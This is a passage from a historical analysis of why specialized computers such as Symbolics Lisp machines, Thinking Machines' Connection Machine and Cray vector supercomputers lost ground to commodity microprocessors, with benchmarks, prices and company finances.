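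The estimate also leaves out other things Lisp machines did well. Procedure calls and returns took almost 25% of the running time on MIPS-X, slightly more than tags did, because Lisp programmers write many short procedures that call one another. Symbolics's hardware managed the stack that such calls depend on. Compiler writers had room to improve here too. *LISP on a reduced-instruction-set processor*, a Stanford thesis that followed up the 1986 study, proposed faster procedure calls, better use of the processor's registers, and better tags.

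### What the compiler writers did

The most effective trick was to store the tag in spare address bits, which added almost no overhead. In Lucid Common Lisp, one of the commercial systems in the NASA tests, a list node took up eight bytes, so every node began at an address divisible by eight. The last three bits of such an address are always zero, and Lucid's programmers used them for the tag.

Suppose that small integers end in the tag bits 00, so the computer stores each integer as four times its value. It stores 5 as 20 and 7 as 28. An ordinary add instruction gives 48, which is the stored form of 12, so the compiled code doesn't have to remove the tags before adding or attach one afterwards. It still has to check the tags, but it can combine the two words with one logical instruction and test the last two bits of the result.

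A compiler can store addresses with 01 as their last two bits. Eliot Moss explained the consequences in a message to a discussion group for compiler writers. The stored address is always one too high, so the compiler subtracts one from the offset, a small constant that a load instruction already adds to the address, and the correction takes no extra time. If a program mistakenly treats an integer as an address, the result is an odd number. A processor that can only load whole words from even addresses will then stop with an error, so the type check takes no extra time either.

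A few extra circuits could speed up the tag checks that remained. The SPARC processor in Sun's Sun-4 workstations had an add instruction that stopped and called a software routine if either number did not end in the bits 00. This was a small version of the Lisp machine's parallel tag check, and Sun sold the chip mainly to people who never used Lisp.

University researchers had already designed a more ambitious version. *Evaluation of the SPUR Lisp Architecture* (Taylor, Hilfinger and colleagues, 1986) described a processor with 40-bit tagged words that made only a few changes to an existing Berkeley RISC design. The processor checked types in parallel with arithmetic, as Symbolics's machines did, and in simulations it ran Lisp at least as fast as a Symbolics 3600. The chip's own designers ran those simulations, so the result deserves some caution, but if it was even roughly right, a Lisp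 processor needed much less specialized hardware than Symbolics was building.

Lisp systems on ordinary computers also got faster because their maintainers kept improving the software. For *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems*, Richard Gabriel collected timings for a common set of test programs from the people who maintained each system between 1981 and 1984. Many of them looked at their rivals' results and then improved their own systems. Over the four years, some systems became two or three times as fast overall, which is 19% to 32% a year from better software. Customers running Lisp programs on ordinary computers got these gains on top of those from faster hardware. The software gains could not go on forever, but they came at a bad time for Symbolics.

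Programmers could also speed up Lisp on conventional machines by declaring types. Ragharan and Galant ran Linpack, a program that solves systems of equations, in Lisp without declarations. It took 657 seconds on the DEC 8800 and 138 on a Symbolics 3675. Adding declarations cut the DEC's time to 157 seconds. The Symbolics machine had run about as fast without them, and with the checks still in place. Steenkiste and Hennessy warned that unchecked arithmetic is safe only if the programmer is certain that all the numbers are small, and that an undetected overflow, where a number becomes too large for its space, can be very hard to find.

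### Speeds and prices

The NASA tests give the most direct comparison between a Symbolics machine and its competitors. The times below are in seconds, for Lisp programs without type declarations. The DEC figures are for Lucid's Lisp system.

| Program | Main work | Symbolics 3675 | Sun-4 | MIPS | DEC 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer | Proving theorems with lists | 31.0 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
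| Browse | Matching patterns | 18.5 | 6.2 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Traverse | Following links in a network | 40.1 | 32.1 | 24.0 | 21.9 |
| Linpack | Solving equations | 138 | 399 | 460 | 657 |

The Symbolics machine was the slowest of the four on Boyer, Browse and Traverse, which are typical Lisp work, but the fastest by a wide margin on Linpack. Its hardware helped most with undeclared arithmetic and arrays, which make up nearly all of Linpack. In list processing, handling tags was a smaller share of the work, so raw speed mattered more. The 3675's processor had a cycle time of about 200 nanoseconds, compared with 40 for the MIPS machine.

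Ragharan and Galant said that their timings did not measure the relative merits of the hardware, and the machines were of different ages. Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics* places the 3675 in the company's second generation of hardware, and two more generations followed. Gabriel also warned that short test programs use a processor's cache unusually well, so they tend to make a machine with a cache look faster than it would be on large Lisp programs, which jump around in memory far more. The table is therefore weak evidence of how a new Symbolics compared with a new Sun in any given year, but it does show that an older Lisp machine could run Lisp more slowly than newer general-purpose computers.

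In 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, according to the trade editor Harvey Newquist, whom Graylin and colleagues quote. Sun's prices started at $14,000, for a computer that ran Lisp well enough for development and could do many other jobs. To match the cheapest Sun's Lisp performance per dollar, the cheapest Symbolics had to run Lisp 2.6 times as fast. Its tag hardware alone could not have provided that speed on Steenkiste and Hennessy's programs, because it could make them at most about 1.5 times as fast.

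Symbolics could still argue that its customers were paying for the software. Noftsker claimed that a programmer was ten times as productive on a Symbolics as on another machine. Nobody appears to have measured this, and the claim applied only to people who had mastered a large and unfamiliar set of commands. Still, the environment had devoted users. Years after leaving the company, Weinreb was writing an airline reservation system in Lisp and wished he had a Lisp machine again.

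### Symbolics in decline

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product revenue fell by 19% in the first of these years and by 32% in the second, while service revenue doubled over the same period through training and consulting. Organizations that already owned Lisp machines were evidently still using them, but the company was finding fewer new buyers, and there may not have been many left. Newquist suspected that the world's 7,000 or so Lisp machines outnumbered the experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb thought this was hyperbole, but an assistant general counsel at Symbolics admitted that during the years of rapid growth nobody had asked what would happen once the company had saturated its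 market.

Moon later told Graylin and colleagues that the age of 80% gross margins in the computer industry was vanishing, "and so was ..." A few thousand sales can pay for a new processor when each machine sells for $100,000, but not for long when the alternative costs $14,000.

### Why the company failed

Weinreb divides Symbolics' customers into two groups. Programmers bought the machines to write software, and Symbolics did well with them. But he and his colleagues knew that real success depended on a second group, who would buy the machines to run software written by others. ICAD, which made a computer-aided design system, was the only outside firm ever to produce an important application that ran solely on Symbolics hardware. Weinreb blames the new workstations from Sun and others, which used ever faster and cheaper processors from the big chip makers, and the improved Lisp systems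 that ran on them. He gives equal weight to the growing body of Unix software.

When Symbolics was founded, every computer maker wrote its own software, so a newcomer with an unusual design was at no special disadvantage. Unix changed this because its programs moved easily between makes of computer. Each new program made all Unix workstations more useful, and each workstation sold enlarged the market for the next program. Symbolics had to match this output with a staff of about a thousand. Its engineers wrote their own operating system, file system, email, window system and documentation viewer, and according to Moon they used no software from anyone else. Even a customer who preferred the Symbolics for Lisp might need a program that existed only for Unix, or want to share the cost of the hardware with colleagues who did other work.

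Lisp became portable in the same way. Lucid's programmers wrote nearly all of their system in Lisp, so they could move it to a new processor by changing only the machine-specific parts. The IBUKI system, which NASA ran on the MIPS computer, translated Lisp programs into C and then used the machine's own C compiler to compile them. Improvements to that compiler therefore also improved IBUKI's Lisp.

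Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics' management. The people they interviewed disagreed about the company's purpose. One called it the preeminent AI company, while Noftsker said it had never been an AI company. Researchers set the agenda according to their own interests. They could not buy the high-resolution monitors they wanted, so they designed their own, and Moon admitted that they wasted a lot of time on early versions of technologies that other firms soon made better and more cheaply. The factory was in California, far from the designers in Massachusetts. When money ran short, investors forced the company to delay or cut two projects that might have helped it compete, a highly integrated processor chip and a version of its Lisp for Intel's 386. Weinreb agrees with much of this and adds that Symbolics signed long leases on offices and a factory that it turned out not to need.

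Some of these failures mattered so much because the competition was improving so quickly. The 3600 series came out about a year late, and the later I-machines about two years late. Rival processors, improving at 52% a year, became 2.3 times as fast in two years. A badly run company in a slower industry might have survived such a delay.

Demand for Lisp machines also depended on their customers' funding. Many customers were building expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from hundreds of if-then rules supplied by human specialists. Some worked well. American Express used one on Symbolics machines to help staff approve credit-card purchases, with a reported internal rate of return of 45% to 67%. But promoters had promised far more, and Weinreb dates the backlash to around 1988. DARPA also cut its funding in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues emphasize money from the Strategic Defense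 Initiative, while Weinreb thinks DARPA's research grants in general were what mattered.

These explanations are compatible, but they imply different outcomes. If bad management was decisive, better-run makers of Lisp machines should have lasted, but Texas Instruments and Xerox, both large, established companies, also left the market. Graylin and colleagues themselves write that Sun's workstations eventually forced out every Lisp machine vendor. This is fairly strong evidence that management affected the speed of Symbolics's fall more than the outcome, although neither large company seems to have been fully committed. Texas Instruments was mostly copying Symbolics's designs, and Xerox had other priorities.

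The timing is weaker evidence about expert systems. Symbolics's product revenue had already dropped by a fifth in fiscal 1987, before the date Weinreb gives for the backlash. But the *Boston Globe* reported "Tough Times for Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence" in September 1986, so enthusiasm may have faded earlier than he remembers.

Sales of Lisp software for Sun workstations would reveal more about why Symbolics lost customers. If customers were simply moving to cheaper hardware, these sales should have risen while Symbolics's fell. If they had lost interest in AI or run out of grants, both should have fallen. Records of what former Symbolics customers bought next would also help. A laboratory that replaced its Lisp machines with Suns running Lisp was responding to price and speed. One that rewrote its programs in C had given up on Lisp for other reasons, perhaps to gain access to Unix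 software, and better Lisp hardware would not have kept it as a customer. Separate figures for customers with and without DARPA money would show how much the funding cuts contributed.

Symbolics' later switch to a faster processor is a partial test of whether better hardware could have saved it. The company first put its own processor on boards that plugged into Macintoshes and Suns. Later, Weinreb writes, it stopped competing with the big chip makers and built a board around DEC's Alpha, one of the fastest microprocessors available. Symbolics no longer depended on its own slow processor, but it still went bankrupt in 1996. By then many customers had left and most new software was for other machines, so we can't tell from the bankruptcy whether the same move would have worked in 1986. But the outcome is consistent with Weinreb's remark that interest in Lisp had, in the end, declined too much.

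## The Connection Machine and its move to standard processors

Thinking Machines gave up its own processor design in 1991, while it was still a leading maker of parallel computers. Symbolics made a similar switch only after many of its customers had left, so the Connection Machine is a better test of whether standard parts could save the maker of a specialized computer.

Danny Hillis conceived the Connection Machine as a graduate student at MIT. Conventional computers were good at long sums but poor at recognizing faces, and he wanted one that could process huge numbers of data items at once, as a brain does. He and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky planned to use it to develop AI software. It would have cost too much for a university laboratory, so they formed a company. Inc. Technology dates the founding to May 1983, though the Computer History Museum gives 1982.

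### One instruction for 65,536 processors

Tucker and Robertson, two of the company's researchers, explained the design in *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine* in 1988. The user's program ran on an ordinary computer, the front end, which could be a DEC VAX or a Symbolics Lisp machine. When the program reached an operation on a large set of data, the front end passed the operation to a sequencer. The sequencer split it into very small steps and broadcast each step to as many as 16,384 processors, which all carried it out simultaneously. A full machine had four sequencers and 65,536 processors. Each processor had 4,096 bits of memory, enough for 128 numbers of 32 bits each.

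Each of the Connection Machine's 4,096 chips held 16 processors, and the wires between the chips formed a 12-dimensional hypercube. The eight corners of an ordinary cube can be labelled with three binary digits, from 000 to 111, so that neighbouring corners differ in exactly one digit. The chips were labelled the same way with 12 digits, and each was linked to the 12 chips whose labels differed from its own in one digit. A message changed one digit of its position with each step, so it could reach any chip in at most 12 steps. This network needed about 25,000 links, while linking every pair of chips directly would have taken more than eight million.

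Each processor added two numbers one bit at a time, starting from the right. In every cycle it read one bit from each number and a carry from a one-bit store called a flag. It then wrote one bit of the sum to memory and the new carry to the flag. The table shows a processor adding 5 (0101) and 7 (0111).

| Cycle | Bits read | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
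| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum bits, read from the bottom up, are 1100, or 12. Meanwhile, the other 65,535 processors went through the same four cycles with their own numbers. Each cycle took 0.75 microseconds, so a 32-bit addition took about 24 microseconds. That was slow for one addition, but the whole machine completed about two billion per second.

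Most programs then had to move the results. To smooth a picture, for example, each processor needs the value of the dot next to its own. All the processors could send a number in the same direction at once, without addresses or collisions. For irregular patterns, such as the connections in an electronic circuit, each message carried an address, and circuits called routers steered it through the hypercube. On the second model, the CM-2, a 32-bit addition took about 26 microseconds, sending the result to a neighbour took 96, and a typical routed message took 600. A processor that fetched one number from a neighbour and added it to its own therefore spent nearly 80% of its time on communication, or 96% if the number came by routed message.

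### Where it was fast and where it sat idle

The design worked well when a problem had many similar parts. Chip designers, for instance, have to arrange thousands of components so that the wires between them are short. One method starts from a random layout and keeps swapping components, accepting some bad swaps early on so that the layout doesn't get stuck. Tucker and Robertson, who worked for the manufacturer, write that this could take 100 to 360 hours for 15,000 components on an unnamed conventional computer but less than two hours on a full Connection Machine, which could try many swaps at once. If a fiftyfold lead had been typical, microprocessors improving by 52% a year would have needed about nine years to catch up.

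Branches were a weakness, as in any SIMD machine. Each processor had a flag that determined whether it stored its results. In a weather model where each processor holds one patch of sky, a rainy patch might need 100 steps and a dry one 10. The machine broadcasts the 100 rain steps while the processors with dry patches discard their results, then broadcasts the 10 dry steps while the processors with rainy patches wait. Every patch therefore takes 110 steps. If a tenth of the patches have rain, the average patch needs only 19 of those steps, so the processors do useful work 17% of the time.

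Nested branches make this worse, since each level can double the number of paths. But the machine could skip a path that no processor needed, because a circuit signaled to the front end whether any processor had a particular bit set.

Gordon Bell, who had designed DEC's VAX computers, criticized the approach on other grounds as well. Bell, in *Ultracomputers* (1992), wrote that SIMD machines suited only a few very large problems and were uneconomical for a normal mixture of jobs. A Connection Machine could serve at most four programs at once, one per sequencer, unless they took turns. Any part of a program that could not run in parallel also left the processors idle. If a fraction $F$ of the work can run in parallel on $N$ processors, the share of their capacity that they use is

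$$E = \frac{1}{F + N(1-F)}$$

To keep 1,000 processors busy even half the time, 99.9% of the work has to be parallel.

Bell was not a neutral critic. In 1990 he had bet Hillis that a computer with fewer than 100 processors would still be the fastest at the end of 1995, and the business magazine *Upside* reported in January 1996 that he had invested in a rival firm, Kendall Square Research. But his criticism of SIMD is consistent with the design that Thinking Machines chose next.

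### Bought-in arithmetic

The first model, the CM-1, had few uses outside AI research. It could not run Fortran and had no floating-point hardware. Howard Resnikov, a research director, had argued from the start for a more flexible design that could handle customers' real problems, but Hillis and the chief executive, Sheryl Handler, overruled him. Inc. Technology reports that the company sold seven CM-1s, with DARPA subsidizing most of the sales, and puts the price at $5 million. The Computer History Museum's *CM-1* record lists a full machine at $2.5 million. Even at the lower price, few AI laboratories could afford one. Resnikov thought that building for AI first had set the company back three years in the wider market.

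Thinking Machines introduced the CM-2 in April 1987. It kept the one-bit processors, gave each one 16 times as much memory and offered an optional floating-point chip for every 32 processors. These chips made floating-point work more than 20 times as fast. Bailey and Frederickson, who used a CM-2 at NASA, report in *Performance Results for Two of the NAS Parallel Benchmarks* that the chips came from an outside supplier, Weitek.

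Dave Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, told Inc. Technology that many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point chips and ignored the one-bit processors. For them, a full CM-2 was in effect 2,048 purchased floating-point chips with an elaborate custom machine around them.

### NASA's comparison

NASA's Ames Research Center had a half-size CM-2 with 32,768 processors and 1,024 Weitek chips, a Cray Y-MP with eight vector processors, and an Intel iPSC/860 with 128 i860 microprocessors. Ames researchers devised eight test problems based on aerodynamics programs and specified them only on paper. Programmers could use whatever method suited their machine, but they had to write nearly everything in Fortran or C.

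One problem generated random numbers and counted how many fell into certain ranges. Its processors hardly needed to communicate, so it should have suited a parallel machine. Bailey and Frederickson reported these speeds in 1991, in billions of floating-point operations per second:

| Machine | Theoretical peak | Sustained | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray Y-MP | 2.66 | 1.10 | 41% |
| Intel iPSC/860 | 7.68 | 0.36 | 4.7% |
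| CM-2 | 14 | 0.44 | 3.1% |

The CM-2 had five times the Cray's peak speed but less than half its sustained speed. Branching can explain only a little of this shortfall. The program discards about 21% of its random pairs before the main calculation, which leaves roughly a fifth of the processors idle during that step. Bailey and Frederickson mainly blamed the two parallel machines' Fortran compilers and mathematical routines, which suggests that better software could have narrowed the gap.

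Both machines did improve. *NAS Parallel Benchmark Results*, by Bailey, Barszcz and colleagues, lists times on this problem of 26 seconds for the Intel, down from 61, and 34 for the CM-2, down from 51, using programs supplied by the manufacturers. The Intel had overtaken the CM-2 through software alone. The table gives the best times for all eight problems, in seconds.

| Problem | Cray Y-MP, 8 processors | Intel, 128 processors | CM-2, 32,768 processors |
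|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 15.9 | 25.7 | 33.7 |
| Equations on a regular grid | 3.0 | 8.6 | 26.0 |
| Equations with irregular links | 2.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Fourier transforms | 4.2 | 9.7 | 18.2 |
| Sorting whole numbers | 1.9 | 13.6 | 56.0 |
| Airflow, first method | 49.5 | 443 | 572 |
| Airflow, second method | 64.6 | 450 | 1,080 |
| Airflow, third method | 114 | 414 | 1,914 |

The Cray was the fastest on every problem, but it cost about $25 million, compared with about $5 million for the CM-2 and about $3 million for the Intel. At those prices, which Bailey and colleagues considered very approximate, the Intel did between 1.7 and 7.7 times as much computing per dollar as the CM-2. The CM-2 did particularly poorly at sorting for a machine with 32,768 whole-number processors. Sorting requires sending a lot of data across the network, and fast arithmetic does little to speed that up.

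Some of the CM-2's times reflect the programming more than the machine. NASA staff wrote its sorting and airflow programs. Thinking Machines cut the sorting time to 21 seconds and the third airflow time to 634 seconds by using hand-tuned library routines, which the rules did not allow. The Intel was still faster on both.

Intel's iPSC/860, introduced in 1990, was also three years newer than the CM-2. At their usual rate of improvement, microprocessors became about 3.5 times as fast in three years, which is more than the Intel machine's lead on six of the eight problems. The CM-2 might therefore have been competitive with a microprocessor-based machine from 1987. Thinking Machines had also released a faster version, the CM-200, which beat the Intel machine on random numbers but took twice as long on the regular grid.

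### The CM-5

By 1990 several companies were building parallel computers from a smaller number of powerful standard microprocessors. These chips were cheap and made it easier to use existing software. Hillis agreed that Thinking Machines should do the same, but only after 18 months of internal argument, according to Inc. Technology.

He and his fellow designers explained in *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (Leiserson, Abuhamdeh and colleagues, 1992) that the CM-2's processors and communication circuits shared a chip, which made it hard to improve one without affecting the other. In the CM-5 they separated the processors from the network with an interface chip. A processor sent a message by writing it to a particular memory address, which any standard microprocessor can do, so the company could adopt a faster processor without redesigning its network. In terms of the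 race formula, this would have brought the company's improvement rate close to that of the microprocessor industry.

In *The CM-5 Connection Machine*, Hillis and Tucker (1993) distinguished the architecture, which should stay the same across models, from each model's implementation of it. They emphasized scalability, a common way of addressing memory spread across the machine, and a way to synchronize all the processors. None of these features requires a custom processor. Hillis and Tucker expected designs of this kind to replace most other supercomputers.

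Each CM-5 node had a Sun SPARC microprocessor, 32 megabytes of memory and vector hardware that could do up to 128 million operations per second. Customers could order 32 to 16,384 nodes. Each node followed its own instructions, so a branch no longer made the whole machine go through both paths. In the weather example, a node could spend 100 steps on each of its rainy patches and 10 on each dry one. A separate control network handled broadcasts and synchronized the nodes, which helped the company keep the CM-2's programming style.

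The CM-5 was only partly a commodity machine. Its peak speed came from the added vector units, and its network was the company's own. Bell still considered it special-purpose. He calculated that a node had to do about 100 operations for every number it sent to another node to avoid waiting for data. He also thought Fujitsu's vector chips would have given the machine 3.3 times the peak speed, though its memory could not have kept up.

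Buying standard processors also made the company dependent on a supplier's schedule. When Thinking Machines announced the CM-5 in October 1991, the SPARC chips it had chosen were not ready. Some machines shipped with older, slower chips, and Inc. Technology says the CM-5 was at first slower than the CM-2. Still, by June 1993 CM-5s held the top four places on the first TOP500 list. The list ranks computers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a task Bell described as the best case for a highly parallel machine.

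### Losses and bankruptcy

Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989. Tech Monitor, reporting on the bankruptcy, dates its last to 1990.

| Year | Sales | Profit or loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $45 million | $0.7 million profit | Inc. Technology |
| 1990 | $65 million | $1 million profit | Tech Monitor |
| 1992 | not given | $17 million loss | Inc. Technology |
| 1993 | $82 million | $20 million loss | Tech Monitor |

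In August 1994 the company filed for bankruptcy protection. It had 425 employees, of whom it was laying off about 140, and 112 of its machines were in use around the world.

The profits had depended on DARPA. In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the agency had subsidized the sale of about 24 Connection Machines, in some cases paying the whole price. Inc. Technology puts the subsidies at a fifth of the company's revenue up to then. If that share held in 1989, the subsidies came to $9 million that year, about 13 times the company's profit. The government then ended the arrangement. Thinking Machines lost its privileged access to public money, although a new federal programme planned to spend several billion dollars on parallel computing through 1996.

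Inc. Technology puts most of the blame on management. After the company's first profit, Handler signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year, or about $37 a square foot, when a software company across the street was paying $8. At that rate, the space would have cost about $1.3 million a year, and the difference accounts for nearly a quarter of the 1993 loss. She also turned down mergers and a stock offering in 1990, when the company was at its most attractive. Richard Fishman, its president at the time of the filing, believed that it had been three years ahead of its rivals in 1989. The argument over standard processors took up half of that lead.

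The lease later made a rescue harder. Inc. Technology says that Sun and IBM were interested in a partnership but unwilling to take on the company's debts. Tech Monitor gives a different account of the talks with IBM. It says IBM wanted Thinking Machines to switch to IBM's PowerPC processor and license some of its software for free in return for a minority stake, and Thinking Machines thought this was too much.

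The effect of competition is harder to assess. Inc. Technology reports that the CM-5 wasn't selling, yet sales in 1993 were higher than in either of the company's two profitable years. Costs had evidently grown faster than sales. Figures for unsubsidized orders of each model would show how many customers preferred the CM-5 to its rivals.

It is hard to blame the custom processors for the bankruptcy, because the company earned its only profits while selling the CM-2 and made its large losses after adopting the SPARC. But this does not show that the switch was a mistake, because the subsidy scandal broke only two months before the CM-5 announcement. NASA's timings are better evidence against the custom design than the bankruptcy, since they compare the machines directly and do not depend on rent or subsidies.

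Even after the company adopted standard processors, their rapid improvement also hurt it in two ways. Its rivals could buy equally good chips, and IBM and Cray Research, both much larger, were developing parallel machines. As chips got faster, customers also needed fewer of them for a given job. David Patterson of Berkeley told *Upside* in late 1995 that even machines costing a few million dollars were unlikely to have more than 64 processors, and that demand for the traditional big supercomputer had disappeared. Kendall Square Research, which had designed its own processors, went bankrupt as well. Thinking Machines emerged from bankruptcy as a small software firm that wrote programs for its former competitors' parallel computers.

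## Vector supercomputers and the "attack of the killer micros"

The Cray Y-MP was faster than both parallel machines on all eight of NASA's test problems. Its design went back to the Cray-1 of 1976 and was extremely good at repeating one short calculation on long rows of numbers. It sped up the other parts of a program much less, and microprocessors caught up on those parts first.

### How a Cray runs a loop

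To add two floating-point numbers, a circuit lines them up, adds their digits and puts the sum into standard form. A *pipeline* splits this work into stages, so that several additions can be under way at once, as on an assembly line. Suppose there are six stages and each takes one clock cycle. Adding 64 pairs one after another takes 384 cycles. In a pipeline, the first sum comes out after six cycles and another follows every cycle, so all 64 take 69.

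This works only if a new pair of numbers arrives in every cycle, so the vector registers hold the numbers ready. To add two rows, the program loads 64 numbers from each row into a separate register, adds the registers and stores the result, using four instructions for 64 additions. A Cray could also *chain* instructions. If the program multiplies each sum by a constant, the multiplier can take each sum as it leaves the adder instead of waiting for all 64. With six stages in each unit, the two operations take 75 cycles instead of 138. Bell and Gray note in *What's Next in High-Performance Computing?* (2002) that this design suited Fortran programs very well, because a few vector instructions could carry out the innermost loops while several processors shared the outermost ones.

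Memory is the harder problem. After a memory chip delivers a number, it needs time to recover before it can deliver another, so designers divided the memory into independent banks and put neighbouring numbers in different banks. If recovery takes eight cycles and there are eight banks, a program that reads neighbouring numbers in order returns to the first bank just as it becomes ready, and one number arrives per cycle. An addition needs two such streams coming in and one going out, so one processor would need 24 banks, and the eight processors of a Y-MP would need 192. From the X-MP of 1982 onward, according to Strohmaier and colleagues, each Cray processor could make three memory transfers at once without using a cache.

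Speeding up such a machine became steadily harder. If the clock runs twice as fast and the memory chips stay the same, each bank takes 16 cycles to recover, and the designer needs twice as many banks. Brooks (1990) wrote in *Killer Micros and vectorized code* that supercomputers of the time had hundreds, if not thousands, of banks. He thought the latest models performed best only on programs with very long rows.

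The circuits were expensive too. Cray built its processors in emitter-coupled logic (ECL), whose transistors carry current all the time. ECL switches quickly but gives off a lot of heat, and designers could fit relatively few ECL circuits on a chip. Microprocessor makers used CMOS, which draws most of its power only when it switches. Bell estimated in 1992 that a supercomputer delivered 500 to 1,000 operations per second per dollar at its theoretical peak, compared with about 5,000 for the CMOS microprocessors in leading workstations.

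### Amdahl's law

Vector hardware does nothing for the parts of a program that handle one number at a time. Amdahl's law, named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters. If a fraction $f$ of the running time can use vector hardware that is $v$ times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/v}$$

Take a program that needs 100 seconds in scalar form, 74 of which can use a tenfold vector unit. Those 74 seconds shrink to 7.4 and the other 26 remain, so the program takes 33.4 seconds and runs 3.0 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the vector unit would save another 3.7 seconds. Doubling the scalar speed would save 13. (Bell's formula for idle processors in a parallel computer is the same law, with $N$ processors in place of the vector unit and the result divided by $N$.)

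The 74% is one of Bell's estimates of how much of a scientific workload consists of vector operations. Treating his estimates as shares of scalar running time gives these speedups:

| Workload | Vector share | With a tenfold vector unit | With an infinitely fast one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned programs | 45% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Tuned programs | 74% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Best applications | 97% | 7.9 | 33 |

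A microprocessor that only matches a supercomputer's scalar speed therefore takes less than twice as long to run untuned programs, even without a vector unit. Programmers at Livermore made what Brooks called an extreme effort to vectorize two of their programs, but each ran only about 50% faster. If the vector unit was ten times as fast as the scalar unit, only 37% of the original running time could have used it.

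### Brooks's claims

On 14 October 1989 Brooks announced on Usenet that the best microprocessors were now faster than supercomputers on scalar code, and that custom processors were doomed in that market. When Preston Briggs of Rice University asked for examples in McCalpin's thread, Brooks cited a mainly scalar program that ran faster on a 40 MHz Intel i860 than on a Cray X-MP. The i860's compiler was new and the Cray's was mature, but the X-MP was by then a generation old.

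Over the next day he added that microprocessors would also take the lead on vector code after "another few years of development". He predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of commodity microprocessors, with hundreds of commodity disk drives working in parallel. Their makers would design the interconnect (the network that joins the processors), the input and output system, the disk error correction and the cooling, and buy the rest.

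Brooks called the chips "killer micros". Strohmaier and colleagues credit him with the phrase. According to the Jargon File's *killer micro* entry, he popularized it around 1990, and some writers credit Eugene Miya instead. The earliest dated evidence, an archived copy of McCalpin's reply to Brooks's first post, favours Brooks. It is dated 14 October 1989 and has the subject line "ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS". Other accounts trace the phrase to a talk that Brooks gave at the Supercomputing 1990 conference. He may instead have given the talk at Supercomputing '89, whose keynote he quoted that November, but both conferences came after the post.

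Brooks also applied Raymond's point about sales volume to the cost of the Cray-3. John Rollwagen, the head of Cray Research, had said at the 1989 conference that developing the machine had cost more than $100 million. Brooks expected eight companies to divide a market that might be only a few tens of machines. If one of them sold 30, it would have to recover $3.3 million in development costs from each, on top of the cost of the hardware. By contrast, the sale of the first Cray-1 had more than paid for that model's entire development. Brooks concluded that, to survive, supercomputer processors would have to become ten times as fast at the same cost, and a hundred times as fast on scalar code.

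### The objections

Robert Colwell of Multiflow, a maker of small supercomputers, accepted the scalar claim but thought it proved little. Supercomputer designers balanced their machines to run vector code extremely well without doing badly on other code, he wrote in McCalpin's thread. If they had wanted the fastest scalar speed, they would have used data caches and left out the vector units. Most of the price came from the memory bandwidth needed to keep every unit busy, so a microprocessor maker that wanted the same performance would have to pay for the same kind of memory.

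McCalpin reported that several of his programs ran more than 100 times as fast on an ETA-10G, a vector supercomputer, as on a workstation with a 25 MHz MIPS R-3000 processor. He needed hundreds of hours on the ETA, and even 100 hours of that work would have taken more than a year on the workstation.

But he also weakened his own example by comparing the ETA with the Titan, a workstation with vector hardware that Ardent had just introduced. The ETA was only 20 times as fast. A scientist with a Titan of their own could run it 24 hours a day, which was equivalent to 1.2 hours on the ETA, so anyone whose daily share of the supercomputer was smaller than that would get results sooner from the Titan. George Seibel of the University of California, San Francisco, similarly argued that hardly anyone had a Cray processor to themselves, so for most users the relevant measure was already computing per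 dollar.

It was harder to answer McCalpin's doubt that mass-market buyers would pay for 24 bytes of memory traffic per cycle. He raised it in response to Brooks's remark that memory makers could easily put the banks inside the memory chip. In March 1990 Brooks reported that Intel had widened the i860's path to memory to 64 bits and that IBM had widened its own to 128 on its faster models. At one transfer per cycle, these paths carry 8 and 16 bytes. As McCalpin had predicted, cost and demand were still obstacles. Brooks admitted that widening the path much further would be too expensive and that chipmakers' marketing departments still needed to be convinced that the special memory chips would sell.

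Some contributors expected the supercomputer market to shrink but not disappear. Bill Davidsen of General Electric thought that faster scalar chips would reduce the number of people who needed vector machines. The remaining customers would have to share the development cost, which would keep prices high.

Ed Hamrick of Convex, which made small vector machines for departments to share, objected that most workstations were idle most of the time. If a user has an average of $J$ jobs running and they arrive at random, the processor is idle for a fraction $e^{-J}$ of the time. At 0.1 jobs per user, a personal workstation is idle 90% of the time. Twenty such users sharing one machine average two jobs between them, so it is idle only 14% of the time, and each dollar spent on the processor buys about nine times as much work. Brooks agreed completely. Livermore's figures for some 300 workstations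 were so embarrassing that someone had asked him not to distribute them. But he thought the idle time justified putting many microprocessors in one shared cabinet, not building a custom processor.

In a later message, Hamrick (1990) pointed out that processors accounted for very little of the cost of a shared machine. Alliant, for instance, charged $500,000 for a computer with eight i860 chips. The memory system largely determined both price and performance, and using a commodity processor did not make the memory system cheap. This was a good reason to expect smaller savings than chip prices suggested, but the high cost of memory did not protect Convex for long. By 1994 Convex was building machines around Hewlett-Packard's microprocessors, and Hewlett-Packard bought the company in 1995.

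### Measurements from 1989 and 1990

The Livermore Fortran Kernels are 24 short loops taken from the laboratory's programs. Only five are fundamentally scalar, so the set favours vector machines. In March 1990 Brooks compared one processor of a Cray Y-MP with the fastest of IBM's new 6000-series RISC workstations. IBM's machine was a third as fast by the geometric mean of the 24 speeds, which he considered a good guide to Livermore's average workload. It was a fifth as fast by the arithmetic mean, which gives more weight to the fastest vector loops.

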